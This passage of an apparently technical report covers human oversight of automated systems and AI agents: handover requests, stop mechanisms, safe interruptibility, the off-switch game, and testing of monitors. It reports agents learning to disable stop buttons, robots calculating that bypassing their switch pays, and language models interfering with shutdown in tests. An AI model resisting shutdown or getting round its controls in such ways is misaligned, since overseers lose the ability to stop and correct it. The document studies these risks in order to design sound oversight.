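> Migration failed with 1,240 constraint errors. Run `python migrate.py --skip-errors`? Allow / Deny

A developer in a hurry will probably click "Allow". The command looks like a routine way past an error, and nothing in the request indicates that it leaves out 1,240 orders. The developer also can't tell what happens if they refuse.

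A better request for the same event would be:

| Part of the request | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Choose what happens to 1,240 orders that have no customer number. |
| Why it arose | The new database requires a customer number. All of these orders date from before 2021. The agent does not know why the numbers are missing. |
| Option A | Copy the orders to a separate table. None are lost, but they will not appear in customers' histories until somebody matches them. |
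| Option B | Leave them out. They will exist only in the old database. |
| Option C | Stop the move. The shop keeps using the old database, and the move needs a new date. |
| What is reversible | A and C are reversible. B is reversible only until Friday, when the team deletes the old database. |
| Deadline | 15:30 today. Copying takes up to 20 minutes, and the maintenance period ends at 16:00. |
| If nobody answers | The agent stops the move (option C). |

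In this version, the agent asks about the orders, which the developer understands, and chooses the command itself. It also states what it doesn't know, so someone who remembers that the shop allowed purchases without an account before 2021 can supply the explanation.

The request does not recommend an option. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with a system's suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. For a serious decision, the agent could show its recommendation only after the developer has chosen, so that the developer reconsiders if the two disagree. For a minor decision, recommending an option in the request saves time and does little harm.

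If the agent has misunderstood the situation, a request it writes will repeat the misunderstanding, however clear the writing is. Ordinary code should therefore fill in whatever it can check, such as the number of orders, the date of the deletion and whether a backup exists. The developer should also be able to open a few of the 1,240 orders.

Such a request takes about half a minute to read, which is fine for a database but too long for a moving vehicle. The operator helping the taxi at the cones had 3.5 seconds to understand the scene. That is only enough time for a picture with the disputed lane marked, one short question and a few possible answers. The designer therefore has to teach operators beforehand what the taxi does after each answer and if none arrives.

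In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose matching each request to the operator's usual work. In their example, an automated air traffic system finds that two aircraft will pass too close. The most efficient solution is to turn one slightly to the right, but this takes it nearer to a neighbouring controller's airspace than the rules normally allow. A left turn breaks no rule but makes the flight longer. The system can calculate both routes but has no authority to ask the neighbour for permission.

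The system therefore consults the controller, who can call the neighbour or choose the left turn, and it calculates how late the turn can be made and still work. The controller never has to take over the aircraft. Nylin and colleagues would time requests according to how busy the controller is, but give the same level of detail in each so that the controller knows what to expect. This is still a design proposal, and they worked with a scripted scenario because no such system exists yet.

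### Checking the person's answer

Even a careful request can receive a wrong answer, as happened with the Waymo taxi and the school bus in Austin. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On a clear, dry morning, the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The taxi, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus. Another passed after the taxi sent its question to a remote agent but before the agent gave the wrong answer. When the taxi drove on, the car behind it followed.

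The Star reports that the passing traffic prompted the taxi's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. If the traffic did prompt the question, the taxi may have had good evidence of its own that the bus was loading, and the drivers illegally passing the bus may have lowered its confidence. The same traffic could have misled the remote agent, but the NTSB has not yet determined why the answer was wrong.

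The wording of the question may have contributed. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. It would have been clearer to ask whether red lights were flashing or a stop arm was out, offer "can't tell" as an answer, and warn the agent that the taxi would drive past after a "No". The NTSB quotes only the question, so the agent's screen may have shown more.

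The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies that answered the senator's questions about remote operators said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office argues that this case casts doubt on that claim. One failure doesn't prove that the vehicles never reject bad advice, but the taxi had little basis for rejecting the answer to a factual question it had asked.

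A system in this position can weigh the operator's answer against its own evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taxi's software gives a 70 per cent chance that the signals are active, and that operators answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. A "No" is 19 times as likely if the signals are off as if they are on, so it reduces the odds that they are active from 70 to 30 to about 0.12 to 1, or an 11 per cent chance. Driving on would then make sense only if passing an active school bus were less than about eight times as bad as waiting for no reason. It is surely much worse than that, so the taxi should keep waiting.

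The system could then send the question to another operator. But if both operators see the same unclear picture, they may make the same mistake, so a second "No" adds little. A picture from another camera, or one taken a few seconds later, would give more independent evidence. The extra check takes time, so it makes sense mainly when the operator's answer contradicts the system's own evidence and allows something dangerous. An answer that keeps the taxi waiting usually needs no extra check.

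The investigation is still open. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that a Waymo car illegally passed another Austin school bus on 25 March.

### Returning control to the system

An answer should authorise only what the operator decided. If the developer chooses option A, the agent may copy those 1,240 orders. If it then finds 300 more with a different fault, it should send a new request. Before acting on an answer, the agent should check that the facts in the request still hold, because somebody may have added or corrected orders since the agent sent it.

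Checking for changes before resuming matters even more when the person has taken over some of the work. In 7 per cent of the interruptions in Anthropic's February study, the user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing or releasing the software. If a developer edits three files while the agent is paused, the agent's earlier reading of them is out of date. The agent should reread them, compare them with its plan and report any conflict before it continues.

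Both sides also need to know when control has passed back. Otherwise, the developer may assume the agent has resumed when it is still waiting for permission, or may keep editing a file the agent is already changing. A short message can prevent this by stating that the agent has resumed, what it is about to do and when it will next need an answer.

Afterwards, the system should tell the operator how the decision turned out. Bainbridge notes that people develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing whether it was effective. The developer could receive a count of the orders copied and any that failed. A remote agent who answered "No" could see a recording of the taxi passing a bus whose stop arms were still out.

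## Letting a person stop the system at any moment

An operator sometimes notices trouble that neither the system nor its monitor has detected, and needs to stop the system without waiting for a handover request. The machinery must halt within a known time. The system must also have no incentive to resist being stopped, because an agent that loses something when interrupted might learn to disable its stop button. Ordinary engineering can mostly provide a reliable halt, but removing the incentive to resist is harder, and much of the research on it concerns simple learning programs and idealised robots.

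### Stop commands that bypass the model

A developer can try to stop a software agent by typing "stop" into the chat. The model then has to read the message, interpret it correctly and act on it. If a command is still running, the model may not read the message for several minutes, and it may then take "stop" to mean only the latest step.

A more reliable stop acts on the program that carries out the model's commands. Whatever the model writes, that program can refuse to start new commands, end those already running and withdraw the agent's passwords. The agent must also have no access to the stop, because it could disable it by accident. For example, if a user asked the agent to free some memory, it could close the process that listens for stop commands.

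### Pausing, redirecting, isolating and terminating

People often need something other than a complete stop. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, imagine a self-driving delivery vehicle in a factory. A worker who has dropped a contact lens in front of it needs it to stop at once. A worker who has loaded the wrong package needs to call it back, and one who knows the usual route is blocked needs to redirect it.

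For a software agent, the main choices are:

| Intervention | What happens | Suits cases in which | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent starts nothing new but keeps its memory and access | The operator needs time to look | Deadlines pass while the agent waits |
| Redirect | The agent continues with new instructions | The work so far is still useful | The agent keeps following part of the old instructions |
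| Isolate | The agent loses its network connection or access to certain data | Data may be leaking, and the operator wants to preserve the evidence | Jobs already running elsewhere continue |
| Terminate | The agent's processes end and it loses all access | The agent is doing serious harm | Work is left half finished |

Current agents handle redirection poorly. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six language models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew an instruction partway through. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions or failed to adjust their earlier work to the new goal. For example, an agent told to order two chairs instead of four might leave four in the basket. Further messages from the user generally helped, but unevenly.

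*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) reports that models that reason at length before answering can behave unpredictably when interrupted, and sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. For an important change, it is therefore safer to pause the agent and check its new plan than to send a correction while it works.

### Stop categories for industrial machines

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They have close equivalents in software:

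| Category | What the machine does | Equivalent for a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to its moving parts immediately | Kill every process at once |
| 1 | Comes to a controlled stop, then cuts the power | Finish or undo the current step, then end the processes and withdraw access |
| 2 | Comes to a controlled stop and leaves the power on | Pause, with memory and access intact |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 0 relies on the fewest working parts, but it doesn't always stop a machine fastest. A heavy flywheel may coast for minutes after a power cut, when its motor could have braked it in seconds. After a category 2 stop, the power is still on, so a control fault could set the machine moving again. A paused agent that keeps its passwords poses a similar risk.

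### The worst-case stopping time

To guarantee a stopping time, a designer adds three maximum times:

T = D + S + R

D is the time the stop command takes to reach the system, S is the duration of the longest step the system cannot interrupt, and R is the time the system then needs to reach a safe state.

Suppose the factory vehicle travels at 1.5 metres per second. The stop command takes up to 0.2 seconds to arrive, the control program takes up to 0.1 seconds to finish its current cycle, and braking at 1 metre per second squared takes 1.5 seconds. In the worst case, the vehicle takes 1.8 seconds to stop and travels about 1.6 metres. A worker who presses the button when the vehicle is one metre from the contact lens may be too late.

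A simple software agent checks for a stop request only between tool calls, so S is the length of the longest possible call. If a test program waits for a key press that nobody will make, the call never ends. S and T therefore have no upper limit, even if 9,999 of every 10,000 calls finish within a minute.

A forced time limit on each call restores the bound. Suppose the operating system signals every call to end after 60 seconds and kills it 5 seconds later if it is still running. S is then at most 65 seconds. If D is 1 second and undoing unfinished changes takes up to 20 seconds, the worst case is 1 + 65 + 20 = 86 seconds. If the stop command can also interrupt a call before its time limit, S falls to the 5 seconds allowed for shutting down, and the worst case falls to 26 seconds.

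The time limit also ends slow calls that were working properly. A designer can allow more time for jobs known to take long, such as running a full set of tests. But if the agent checks for stop requests only between calls, the longest time allowed for any call determines S.

### Stopping sub-agents and remote jobs

Ending a call doesn't always end the work. If the agent has started a job on a rented server, killing the program on the developer's computer may leave the job running. The agent may also have started *sub-agents*, other agents that each do part of the task.

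A central program should keep a list of every job and sub-agent. When the operator presses stop, the program should block new jobs, end everything on the list, and report anything that does not confirm it has ended. It has to block new jobs first, because otherwise a sub-agent could start one while the program is ending the old ones.

Contacting every sub-agent directly also stops the system faster than passing the command down a chain. Suppose an agent has a sub-agent, which has a sub-agent of its own, and each can take 65 seconds to finish a step before it responds to a stop or passes it on. Stopping all three can take 195 seconds if the command goes down the chain, but at most 65 if it goes to all of them at once.

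A network fault can keep the command from arriving, which leaves D without an upper limit. A *lease* solves this problem. For example, each job could have permission to run for only 30 seconds at a time, and the central program could renew that permission every 10 seconds until somebody presses stop. If the connection fails, the job ends by itself within 30 seconds. However, a 40-second network fault would also end every healthy job.

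### When an immediate halt makes things worse

Suppose an agent moves $500 between two accounts by subtracting it from one and then adding it to the other. If the system stops between these actions, $500 is missing from the records, even though finishing the transfer might have taken only a fraction of a second.

Finishing the current step is the wrong choice if that step is harmful, as when an agent is sending customer records to an outsider. The stop program may be unable to tell whether a step is harmful, so the designer can offer two commands. A normal stop finishes or undoes the current step within a fixed time, while an emergency stop halts everything immediately. If a normal stop exceeds its time limit, the program should automatically switch to an emergency stop.

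Shorter steps make this choice less important. Moving a million records at 5,000 per second takes 200 seconds as a single step. If the agent moves them in batches of 10,000, and saving each batch takes an extra 0.1 seconds, each step takes 2.1 seconds. The whole job takes 210 seconds, or 5 per cent longer.

The agent can pause safely between batches. At each of these points, it should save a record of what it has finished and what remains, and the record should survive if the agent's processes end. Without this record, a restarted agent might pay the same invoice twice.

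Undoing completed steps also requires a record. Before each change, the program can save the old value or a command that reverses the change. It should undo changes in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Some actions can't be reversed this way. For example, a refund returns a customer's money but doesn't undo an overdraft the payment caused.

### Planning with actions that can be broken off

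Whether an action can be interrupted also affects what the system should do before anyone intervenes. Suppose a fire station lies between two fires, each ten minutes away in opposite directions. The planning software favours fire A, but a human commander will give a decision in four minutes and has a 30 per cent chance of choosing fire B. The extra delays, compared with driving straight to the right fire, are:

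| Plan | If the commander chooses A | If the commander chooses B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the decision | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Leave for A, with no way to turn back before arriving | 0 | 20 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Leave for A, able to turn back at any time | 0 | 8 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

The software should send the engine immediately if the engine can turn back on the way, and wait if it can't. A planner that assumes every action runs to completion would miss the best plan.

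*Improving adjustable autonomy strategies for time critical domains* (2009) introduces a planning method in which the system can interrupt an action at any moment. It uses the method to plan for disagreements between a person's decision and the agent's, and tests it in a disaster response simulation.

### How interruptions can bias learning

A fast, reliable stop is not enough if the system learns to avoid it. This can happen in *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible.

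Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for that trip. This lowers the average reward for working outside to 0.5, ignoring the time spent going out, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

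In this example, the robot only avoids the place where people interrupt it. If it could lock the door to keep them out, it might learn to do that instead.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make an interruption look like the agent's own choice. The agent has a *base policy*, which is its normal way of choosing actions, and an *interruption policy*, such as "stop moving". The policy it follows is

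θ × I × (interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (base policy).

I is 1 when the agent should be interrupted, for instance because someone has pressed the button, and 0 when it shouldn't. Values in between are also possible. θ is the probability that the agent obeys when I is 1.

A base policy is *safely interruptible* if it eventually performs as well as the best policy for an agent that will never be interrupted again. For every rule about when to interrupt and every interruption policy, there must be some schedule, with θ rising towards 1, on which this holds. The strong version of the definition requires the shortfall from the best policy to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the shortfall's average over time.

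Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. *Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are standard methods that estimate the value of each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the value of the next action, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best next action, while Sarsa uses the one the agent actually takes.

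Suppose the warehouse robot makes a single trip, γ is 0.9, and stepping outside earns nothing by itself. Once outside, the robot's best action is to carry a box, worth 1, but half the time an interruption forces it to shut down, worth 0. Under Q-learning, the estimated value of stepping outside is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, whether or not an interruption follows. Under Sarsa, it is the average of 0.9 and 0, which is 0.45. Sorting a box inside is worth 0.6, so the robot goes out if it uses Q-learning and stays in if it uses Sarsa.

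Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense under certain conditions, and that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. A small change corrects Sarsa by having it update its estimates with an action chosen by its base policy instead of the one the interruption forced on it.

The proof for Q-learning requires a button that sometimes fails, because an agent that is always interrupted in some situation may never learn how to act there. One schedule that satisfies the proof lets the agent ignore up to 1/ln(t) of interruptions after t steps, which is 14 per cent after a thousand steps and 7 per cent after a million. The agent chooses at random at each step whether to ignore the button, so holding it down soon works, but no one should rely on such a button as the only emergency stop. A designer can add one that always works, though the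 proof may then no longer apply.

The proof also assumes a finite number of situations, each of which the agent can reach from any other. It therefore doesn't cover cases where the agent can do permanent damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Orseau and Armstrong prove the weak version for a much wider range of predictable environments, but only for an ideal agent that no real computer could run. They also assume that the designers have specified the reward correctly. They leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, which the agent should prepare for by bringing its work to a convenient stopping point.

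### Moving the agent into a virtual world

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes hiding the interruption from the robot's software. When the operator presses the button, the software receives data from a simulation instead of the real sensors, and its commands move a simulated robot. The operator can then steer the real robot to safety while the software continues to collect simulated reward.

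Returning control takes two stages. First, a non-learning copy of the software drives the real robot back to a state with the highest reward observed so far, while the original keeps learning in the simulation. The original then takes over the real robot again, so the journey back doesn't count as a loss in its learning.

Riedl and Harrison tested this in a simple grid world with a Q-learning robot. The robot earned 10 points for each time step in a goal square and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around and regularly pressed a button that moved the robot away from the goal, but the robot could disable the button.

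| Set-up | Reward per trial | Did the robot disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions during training, with the simulation and two-stage return | 9,967 | No |
| The same, but with an immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The reward with the two-stage return includes simulated reward, because the real robot spent 263 steps away from its goal. When the researchers moved the button and removed the penalty for being elsewhere, the robot with an immediate return disabled the button every time, but the robot with the two-stage return still did not disable it.

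The robot in the third row used Q-learning and learned to disable the button. This may not contradict Orseau and Armstrong's proof, which defines an interruption as a change in the agent's own actions. If the grid-world robot instead recorded that it tried to stay in the goal square and ended up elsewhere, being moved would count as an ordinary feature of its environment, and Q-learning would lead it to seek ways to prevent that.

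The virtual world has to match the real one closely. If tasks are harder there, the agent may learn to avoid the button, and if they are easier, it may try to get itself interrupted. A grid world is easy to copy, but a simulation for a coding agent would have to imitate every website and server the agent might contact. Riedl and Harrison do not prove that their method always works, and they offer no guarantee if the agent can inspect and change its own code.

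### The off-switch game

A different approach is to give the agent an incentive to keep its off switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is designed to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act immediately and bypass the switch, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off.

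Suppose the robot estimates an 80 per cent chance that an action is worth 10 to the person and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Being switched off is worth 0. The expected values are:

- acting immediately: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4;
- switching itself off: 0;
- waiting for a person who always decides correctly: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot should leave the switch usable because the person will use it only when the action is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person to decide is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad. The benefit comes from what the person knows, so waiting for someone who pressed the switch at random could never beat the better of the other two options.

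### Objections to the game's assumptions

People don't always decide correctly. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Their model of human error assumes that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any pattern of human error. The value of waiting becomes

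When a person can stop an action, its expected value is (chance the action is good) × (chance the person allows a good action) × (average gain) − (chance it is bad) × (chance the person allows a bad action) × (average loss).

In the earlier example, suppose the person allows 95 per cent of good actions and stops only 13.6 per cent of bad ones, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Waiting is then worth 4.14, barely more than the 4 from acting immediately. If the person allows only 90 per cent of good actions, waiting is worth 3.74, so the robot does better by bypassing the switch. An operator who stops reading requests carefully therefore weakens the robot's reason to obey.

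The robot's reason to wait also shrinks as it becomes more confident. With the same gain and loss, and a person who is equally reliable for good and bad actions, the results are:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | How often the person must be right for waiting to be better |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | more than 67% |
| 95% | 8.5 | more than 90% |
| 99% | 9.7 | more than 98% |

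A robot that is completely certain never gains from waiting for a person's decision, and it loses by waiting if the person might make a mistake. This holds even if its certainty is misplaced, which is when the person most needs the switch. Too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a robot that refers every decision to a person is of little use.

The game also leaves out any loss caused by waiting. If the delay causes a loss of 5 in the first example, the value of waiting falls from 8 to 3, and the robot does better by acting immediately. Most importantly, the game assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit the person. A robot with some other goal would have no reason to value the person's judgement, so the game offers no protection if the designer gives the robot the wrong goal.

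### How far this applies to language-model agents

The model behind a coding agent usually doesn't learn while it works, so stopping it does not immediately teach it to avoid being stopped. But the company could introduce a bias later by training the model on records of interrupted sessions. The proof for Q-learning is little reassurance, because developers generally train language models with methods that adjust the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

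The off-switch game does not transfer directly to language models, because a language model does not explicitly calculate how much an action is worth to the user and then compare acting with waiting. Instructions to respect the user's wishes may make the model ask more often, but they don't provide the guarantee proved for the game's idealised robot.

An agent can have a reason to resist being stopped even if it has not learned from past interruptions, since stopping it keeps it from finishing its task. In some tests, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The designer should therefore train the model to accept being stopped, but also build a stop mechanism that works if the training fails.

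### What the Singapore Consensus recommends

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which followed a meeting in May. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including interruptibility and human oversight. It divides the work among the companies that develop agents, those that deploy them, and others who share responsibility:

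| Who is responsible | Interruptibility | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Build stop and override controls outside the agent's reasoning. Allow redirection without ending the whole job, and offer a range of responses from slowing the agent to terminating it. | Build tools for oversight by people, with or without AI assistance, and ways for the agent to pause and ask. Use its record to decide when to relax approvals. |
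| Deployers | Decide when to intervene, in proportion to how serious the problem is. | Choose a suitable mix of approval, monitoring and later review, based on each action's risk, reversibility and complexity. |
| Whoever runs the agent's environment or coordinates its sub-agents | Reverse the agent's effects where necessary, as well as halting it. | Maintain oversight across all sub-agents and organisations involved. |

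The principles reflect rules and guidance from several governments. The European Union's AI Act calls for people to be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or similar control, and China's framework calls for "one-click control" of highly autonomous operations. IMDA recommends running an agent's kill switch on a separate control system that the agent cannot change.

The interruptibility principle does not set a maximum stopping time, so a stop button that takes an hour to work could meet much of the guidance, even though an agent can send thousands of emails in that time. A deployer can set a limit for each type of work, such as 30 seconds for an agent that handles payments, and require the developer to show that D + S + R stays below it.

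The companion report also says that its controls address agents that malfunction or that somebody has misused or compromised. It does not cover agents that work as built but effectively pursue the wrong goals. Such agents may have the strongest reason to resist a stop, so keeping the controls out of their reach is necessary but may not be enough.

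## Testing the handover before and after release

A team that has built a handover needs to know how often it fails and at which step. The team can't learn this from a few successful demonstrations, because during them the operator is alert, the network works and everyone knows a request is coming.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-handover rate | Missed handovers, divided by all decisions that needed a person | Nobody looks for errors among the decisions that the monitor let through |
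| Needless-handover rate | Needless handovers, divided by all decisions the system would have got right | The team divides by the number of requests instead |
| Time to an answer | 99th percentile, counted from when the problem arises | The team leaves out requests that nobody answered |
| Time to a safe state | 99th percentile, counted from the problem or from the press of the stop button | The clock stops while a job is still running elsewhere |
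| Correct human decisions | Correct answers, divided by all answers | The team mixes good and bad proposals |
| Harm after handover | Handovers followed by harm within a set period, divided by all handovers | The team counts only harm that it blames on the operator |

Leaving out unanswered requests can hide the worst delays. Suppose operators answer 980 of 1,000 requests, and 99 per cent of those answers arrive within 40 seconds. The 99th percentile for all 1,000 requests still has no upper limit, because 2 per cent of them never get an answer.

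Scoring good and bad proposals together can make a careless operator look excellent. If 10 of 1,000 proposals are bad, an operator who approves everything is right 99 per cent of the time but stops none of the bad ones.

Harm after a handover is the hardest measure to agree on. Senator Markey asked seven driverless vehicle companies to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. Interiano replied for Aurora that its specialists only give advice and the truck stays in control, but didn't say whether bad advice had ever contributed to an incident. A team can avoid this problem by counting every harmful or illegal manoeuvre within, say, a minute of a remote assistant's answer and investigating the cause afterwards. The count would include the Austin taxi that passed a school bus after a wrong answer.

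### When the number of requests falls

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a week, of which 100 are wrong. Its monitor refers 300 decisions to a person, including 90 of the wrong ones. After a software update, it refers only 150, and 45 of those are wrong. The system may have improved, or the monitor may have become worse at detecting errors:

| | Before the update | Better system | Blinder monitor |
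|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Requests | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Requests about a real error | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 5 | 55 |

The request log is the same in the last two columns, so nobody can use it to tell the two cases apart. The difference is in the 9,850 decisions that the monitor let through. In a random sample of 1,000 of them, the team should find at most one error if the system has improved, but five or six if the monitor has got worse. The team can also run the old monitor silently beside the new one and examine the decisions that only the old one flags.

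Waymo told Markey in its letter that improvements to its software have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile. That may be true, but the rate would also fall if the cars drove more miles on easy roads, or if the company stopped making certain kinds of requests, as it did for dark traffic lights.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now, and it attributes the drop to better lane changing and avoidance. Without the totals, readers can't tell whether its cars need less help. For example, the percentages would be the same if the number of obstacle interactions had stayed at 90 while the total rose from 100 to 1,500.

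### A sequence of tests

The team should set a pass mark for each test before running it. It should begin by testing each step of the handover separately, which takes few resources and shows where a fault lies. It can give the monitor recorded decisions with known correct answers, send dummy requests over the network, and show operators recorded scenes. Waymo trains its remote staff on playbacks of real events, and May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations.

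The next test covers every step of the handover. The team creates a problem in a working system and measures the time until the system is safe again. This can expose faults between steps, such as an answer that reaches the taxi in a form its software can't read.

The remaining tests recreate the conditions in which handovers tend to fail:

- **Unexpected cases.** The team plants known errors in an operator's normal work. Software must intercept the answers so that no real vehicle or agent acts on them. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts, so a company with similar hours should plant equally difficult cases in the first and last hours and compare the results.
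- **A cut connection.** The team cuts the connection before the request leaves, while the operator is reading it, and after the operator has answered. It then restores the connection and checks that the system does not carry out an old answer. A very slow connection needs its own test, because the system may not recognise it as a failure.
- **An absent operator.** Nobody answers, and the team checks that the fallback starts on time and ends safely. In a second version, the answer arrives one second after the fallback begins, to test whether the system tries to follow both.
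- **A surge.** Hundreds of vehicles or agents ask at once. The team measures the longest wait as well as the average, and checks whether every system can stay safe for that long.
- **A stop during the longest action.** The tester presses stop just after the longest uninterruptible step begins. If a 65-second step runs once an hour, a press at a random moment falls within it less than 2 per cent of the time, so random tests would probably miss the worst case.

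The right test result depends on the system's design. Motional says that if the connection fails during a remote session, its cars move to or stay in a safe position and stop. Waymo says its cars can instead keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. A tester who treated any further movement as a failure would wrongly fail Waymo's design.

A California law that the governor signed on 30 September 2026 will require companies to prepare for surges by maintaining enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. Most of the law's requirements take effect on 1 July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). However, a company could have 500 working connections and only 70 people to answer them. A California Legislature analysis of the bill describes a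 requirement for at least one remote assistant or driver for every three driverless taxis, but Legal 500's summary of the signed law doesn't mention this ratio.

The team should repeat the tests whenever it changes the system, the monitor or the information that operators see. A new model can make different errors from the old one, and a monitor that caught the old errors may miss the new ones.

### What to record at each transfer

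The United Nations regulation for automated motorway driving requires a data recorder that shows how the system and the driver interacted. The car must record each time the system switches on or off, each transition demand, each fallback stop and each detected collision, among other events. For a transition demand, the record includes the reason, such as a planned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver. If the driver takes over, the record also shows whether they used the off switch, the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator.

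Every entry has a date and time, and investigators must be able to tell which software version was running. If several events share a time stamp, the record must preserve their order. The data must survive a crash of a specified severity and remain readable if the car loses main power. The manufacturer must also protect the data against tampering. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest.

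A remote operator or a software agent needs similar records:

| What the car records | Equivalent for a taxi with remote staff or a software agent |
|---|---|
| The transition demand and its reason | The request, what triggered it and its deadline |
| How the driver took over | The answer, who gave it, and when they opened the request |
| Any reduction or suppression of the driver's input | Any answer the system rejected or changed, and why |
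| The start of the fallback stop | The start of the fallback, and when the system became safe |
| A detected collision | Any harm that somebody discovers later |
| The software version | The versions of the system and monitor, and the monitor's threshold |

The record should also include what the operator saw. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a careless operator or a blurred picture. Recording should start when the problem arises. Aurora's session recordings start when a specialist opens the remote assistance tool, so a team relying only on such recordings would miss the time the truck spent waiting for a specialist.

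The motorway car's records are better for working out who was driving than for measuring how well the driver took over. Time stamps show whole seconds and may be up to one second out, which is a large error for a takeover that lasts about three seconds. The required entries also don't show when the driver first looked at the road. A missed handover has no entry of its own, so if the car should have issued a transition demand but didn't, the record may show only that the system was on when the collision happened.

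### How much a sample can prove

Anthropic reported that its command reviewer missed 17 per cent of overreaching actions, or about 9 of the 52 real cases tested. If those 52 were a random sample of all such actions, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true miss rate would run from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The same test measured the rate of needless blocks far more precisely because it used 10,000 harmless actions, which gives an interval of about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent.

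Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a change has helped. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 17 to 10 per cent, a team would need about 370 dangerous cases for each version. Testing both versions on the same cases usually reduces this number.

A test with no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so the test cannot rule out a rate of about 1 per cent at the usual level of confidence. A quick approximation for the upper limit is 3/n:

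| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent.

The same number of trials is useful for timing. The slowest of 300 independent handovers has a 95 per cent chance of taking longer than the true 99th percentile, so its time is a cautious estimate of that percentile. For the 99.9th percentile, the team would need about 3,000 handovers.

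These calculations assume independent trials. If a team runs 30 scenarios ten times each, it has 300 results, but the ten runs of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the 300 results carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. If no run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 5 per cent instead of 1. Adding scenarios is usually more useful than repeating the same ones.

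### Why synthetic cases may not predict real ones

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for differences between the test cases and those the system will encounter. People who write synthetic cases tend to include the dangers they know about, and they are often the same people who designed the monitor.

Suppose a monitor catches 98 per cent of obvious errors and 60 per cent of subtle ones. If 90 per cent of the synthetic errors are obvious, the monitor catches 94 per cent in the test. If only 30 per cent of real errors are obvious, it catches 71 per cent in use. Testing ten times as many synthetic cases would make the 94 per cent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 71 per cent.

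A team can reduce this problem by reporting a separate rate for each type of error, then weighting the rates by how common each type is in real use. It can also replay real incidents and run the monitor silently on live decisions before it can block them. But real incidents come mostly from errors that somebody noticed, so the team still has to search for unnoticed ones after release.

Synthetic cases are still necessary for rare and dangerous events, because it would be unsafe to wait for 300 real emergencies before testing a stop button. A failure on a realistic synthetic case proves that the system has a weakness, so these cases are much better for finding faults than for estimating how often the system will succeed in use.

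### From an error to its correction

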